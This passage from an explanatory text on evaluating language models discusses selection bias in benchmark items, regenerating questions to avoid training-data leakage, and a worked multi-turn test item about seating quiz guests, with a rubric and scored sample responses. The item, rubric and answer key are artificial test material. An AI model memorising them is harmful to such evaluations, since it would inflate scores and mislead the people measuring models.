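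The published results show signs of this effect. With the automatic judge, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that was not used in the selection, averaged 16.9%, while GPT-4o, which was used, averaged 12.9%. The small model is unlikely to be better at conversation. Most of its advantage came from versioned editing, and it did worse than GPT-4o on self-coherence (6% versus 18%). Sirdeshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is biased against the six models.

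Scores on items selected this way also don't show how common a failure is. To estimate how often models contradict themselves in ordinary use, a tester would need a random sample of real conversations, including those in which nothing went wrong.

### Regenerating items to prevent leaks

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in training data. Bang and colleagues avoid this in HalluLens by generating new questions for each evaluation. For the short-answer test, a program picks 5,000 Wikipedia pages, 500 from each of ten difficulty levels, and one section from each page. A language model writes a question about the section and answers it from the text. If it can't answer, it writes another question. The program discards questions whose answers are longer than ten words.

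The drawback is that two models tested at different times don't answer the same questions. Bang and colleagues kept the mix of difficulty levels constant and found that scores had an average standard deviation of about one percentage point over three runs. Two equally good models tested on different sets could therefore differ by almost three points by chance. New questions also bring new errors. In a sample the researchers checked, 97.2% of the generated answers were correct, which suggests about 140 wrong answers in a set of 5,000.

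A tester can avoid most of these problems by saving each generated set, using the same set for every model in a comparison, and publishing it once it is no longer in use so that others can check the scores. Generating new items doesn't stop developers from training on items made by the same method, as happened with IFEval's templates, so testers should occasionally change the method too.

Tests of instructions and self-contradiction are easier to regenerate than tests of facts. A program can change the prices in the pottery class example and calculate the new answer without a language model.

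### A complete item

The following item tests whether a model keeps to an early instruction and whether it contradicts an earlier reply. In it, the user is hosting a quiz for four guests.

| Turn | User's message | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | My screen reader garbles lists and tables, so use only full sentences for this whole conversation. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev are coming to my quiz. Put two at the red table and two at the blue one. | Sets the instruction and asks for a seating plan |
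| 2 | How long should ten questions take? | Irrelevant |
| 3 | Should Ana and Ben swap places? No, leave everyone where they are. | Proposes a change and rejects it |
| 4 | Is popcorn too noisy for a quiz? | Irrelevant |
| 5 | Everyone's here. Where is each person sitting? | Tests both failures |

In the fixed-history version, the first reply is "Ana and Dev are at the red table, and Ben and Chloe are at the blue table." The other prewritten replies are single sentences that don't mention who sits where. Because the seating plan isn't a fact about the world and the user never states it, a final response that gives a different plan can contradict only the assistant's first reply.

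The last question would normally be answered with a list, so the model has to remember the instruction. The rejected swap supplies a plausible wrong answer. Before using the item, the tester should check that the irrelevant messages don't affect the plan. The message "Dev is running late" would be unsuitable because it might mean that Dev isn't sitting anywhere yet.

In the control version, the tester removes the first sentence of turn 1 and replaces turn 3 with an unrelated question of similar length. If the model answers with a list in the control but with sentences in the test, the instruction caused the difference. If it answers with sentences in both, the item gives little evidence about whether the model follows the instruction. If it gets the seating right in the control but wrong in the test, the rejected swap probably caused the error.

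**Rubric.** The judge answers three questions about the final response:

1. Gate: Does it say which table each of the four guests is at?
2. Does it use only full sentences, with no list or table? (Several short sentences on separate lines are acceptable.)
3. Does it put Ana and Dev at the red table, and Ben and Chloe at the blue one?

If the answer to question 1 is no, the score is zero. Otherwise, questions 2 and 3 are worth half each. A model that announces a new plan also fails question 3, because the user said to leave everyone where they were, but the tester should record this as a broken instruction, not a self-contradiction.

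| Final response | Gate | Full sentences | Same plan as before | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Dev are at the red table. Ben and Chloe are at the blue one. | Pass | Pass | Pass | 100% |
| A list with two lines: "Red: Ana, Dev" and "Blue: Ben, Chloe" | Pass | Fail | Pass | 50% |
| Ben and Dev are at the red table. Ana and Chloe are at the blue one. | Pass | Pass | Fail | 50% |
| Everyone is sitting where we agreed earlier. | Fail | Pass | No plan to compare | 0% |

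Only the first response passes under strict accuracy. The last one follows the instruction and contradicts nothing, but it doesn't tell the user where anyone is sitting, so the item needs a gate. The tester should run all four responses through the judge before testing any models. If the judge's verdicts differ from those in the table, the tester needs to fix the rubric or replace the judge.

To use the model's own history, the tester needs a program that reads the seating plan from the model's first reply. The program then puts the right names into question 3 and picks one guest from each table for the swap proposed in turn 3. If the first reply doesn't give a complete plan, the tester should exclude that run from the contradiction rate and report it separately.

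This example has only four guests so that it is easy to follow, but a real test should be harder. There are only six ways to seat four guests, so a model that guessed would be right one time in six. With 12 guests at four tables of three, there are 369,600 possible plans, and a program could generate a new one for every run.
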